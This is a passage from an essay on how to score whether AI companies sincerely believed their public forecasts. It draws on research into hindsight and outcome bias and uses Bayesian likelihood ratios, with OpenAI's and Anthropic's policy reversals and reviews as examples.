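Scorers are prone to hindsight bias because they already know what happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) summarizes the classic experiment, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. He described a situation to people and told some of them how it had ended. He then asked that group what probability people who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

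The effect of hindsight is fairly large. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the real outcome at about 59% in hindsight, and at about 49% when they then tried to answer as if they did not know it. Researchers have also found that the bias has separate parts. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who had learned an outcome rated it less foreseeable than they had beforehand, the reverse of the usual effect, yet they misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened. This is one more reason to quote a company's words from the time instead of relying on former employees' memories.

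A modest hindsight bias can turn a weak case against a company into a strong one. In the earlier example, 50% of sincere speakers and 60% of insincere ones miss. If hindsight makes the misses look easier to avoid, the scorer may think that only 40% of sincere speakers would have missed, which raises the likelihood ratio for each miss from 1.2 to 1.5. After six independent misses, the scorer would put the probability of insincerity at 74% instead of the correct 43%.

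Outcome bias, which affects a different judgement, is the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well, even when the outcome gives no new information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. He was cured in some versions and died in others.

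| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| A physician chooses the heart operation | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| The patient chooses the heart operation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A physician chooses a liver operation | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| The patient chooses a liver operation | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The odds were the same in both versions. If 92% of patients live to 70 and the rest die at once, the heart operation adds about 3.8 years on average (0.92 × 15 years, minus the 10 years they would live without it), so it was a reasonable choice whether or not the patient survived. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a much larger replication with 692 participants, found a stronger effect than the original, even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

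Baron and Hershey told their participants everything the physician knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. But Baron and Hershey note that a decision-maker often knows more than the judge, and a bad result is then a reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew the odds were bad. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. An AI company has private test results, usage data and financial plans, so a scorer who ignored outcomes altogether would be too generous. How much weight to give an outcome depends on how much the company knew that outsiders didn't. OpenAI had private information about how people used its API, but probably knew little more than anyone else about how governments would respond to AI.

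### What to record besides the verdict

The direction of an error matters even for a single forecast, because an error against the company's interest suggests sincerity. In the earlier example, such an error has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and lowers the probability of insincerity from 20% to 9%. OpenAI's estimate of what AGI would cost may be such an error, since it was far too low and a higher estimate would have been a better argument for taking investors' money. The scorer should decide which direction favours the company before looking at the result. This is difficult for GPT-2, because warning that a model is dangerous restrains the company but also advertises the model.

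Scorers can use rival forecasts to estimate how often a sincere person would have made the same error. Suppose an insincere company would make a particular wrong forecast 80% of the time. If six out of ten informed outsiders with no stake made it too, the likelihood ratio is about 0.8/0.6, or 1.3. If only one of the ten did, it is 8. When everyone makes the same mistake, as experts did in failing to predict Gorbachev's reforms, the mistake is not evidence of dishonesty. Outsiders with a stake, such as competitors or campaigners, are a less reliable guide.

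A company's public review of its own forecasts is further evidence of whether it believed them. Suppose that 30% of sincere companies publish a review that admits a failure, compared with 10% of insincere ones. Such a review then triples the odds that the company was sincere. The lack of one multiplies the odds of insincerity by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, because most sincere companies don't publish one either. The admission must be specific enough to embarrass the company. Clark's essay on GPT-2 and Anthropic's grading of its 2023 hopes both name things that went wrong, whereas either sort of company could publish a review in which every policy succeeded.

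A company's response to a failed forecast is the best evidence of its motive. If the forecast was the real reason for a policy, the company should reconsider the policy when the forecast fails. It might drop the policy, shorten it or explain what else now supports it. If the policy continues unchanged under a new reason, the forecast was probably not the real reason. But a company may keep a policy for innocent reasons, such as contracts or hires that make reversing it expensive, or other changes in circumstances. A change of policy can mislead too, because it may have other causes. OpenAI published gpt-oss after rejecting its earlier view of open weights, but by then it had a new competitor to answer.

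The scorer can look for these signs without access to the company, but the signs are not independent. A company with candid employees is likely both to review its forecasts and to change its policies, so multiplying the four likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence.

### Few cases, famous cases and many authors

The six reversals are a small and closely related sample. Five involve OpenAI, where some of the same people shaped several decisions. If Altman tends to be optimistic, that could explain errors in more than one case.

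Scoring only well-known forecasts creates another problem. Suppose that honest companies make 100 public forecasts and 25 turn out wrong in the companies' favour. Journalists write about the most embarrassing ones, and a critic can easily assemble six. The critic's list would look like the run of favourable errors in the first example, but it doesn't help show whether the companies were sincere, because the critic could have compiled the same list if they had been dishonest. To avoid this, a scorer has to choose cases by a rule that ignores the results, such as including every change that a company makes to its published safety policy within a given period.

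Whether the company believed a forecast may have no single answer. Researchers, lawyers, executives and publicists all work on an announcement, and the published reason may be the one the fewest of them objected to. Some of Altman's colleagues, for example, disagreed with him about open weights in 2025. A forecast can also lose its caveats as it passes from a doubtful analyst to a confident executive, as the planner's figures did before the politician announced them, and the executive may then repeat it sincerely. In such a case it is more useful to ask what the decision-makers had heard about the forecast's weaknesses, though outsiders can seldom find out until someone publishes the drafts.
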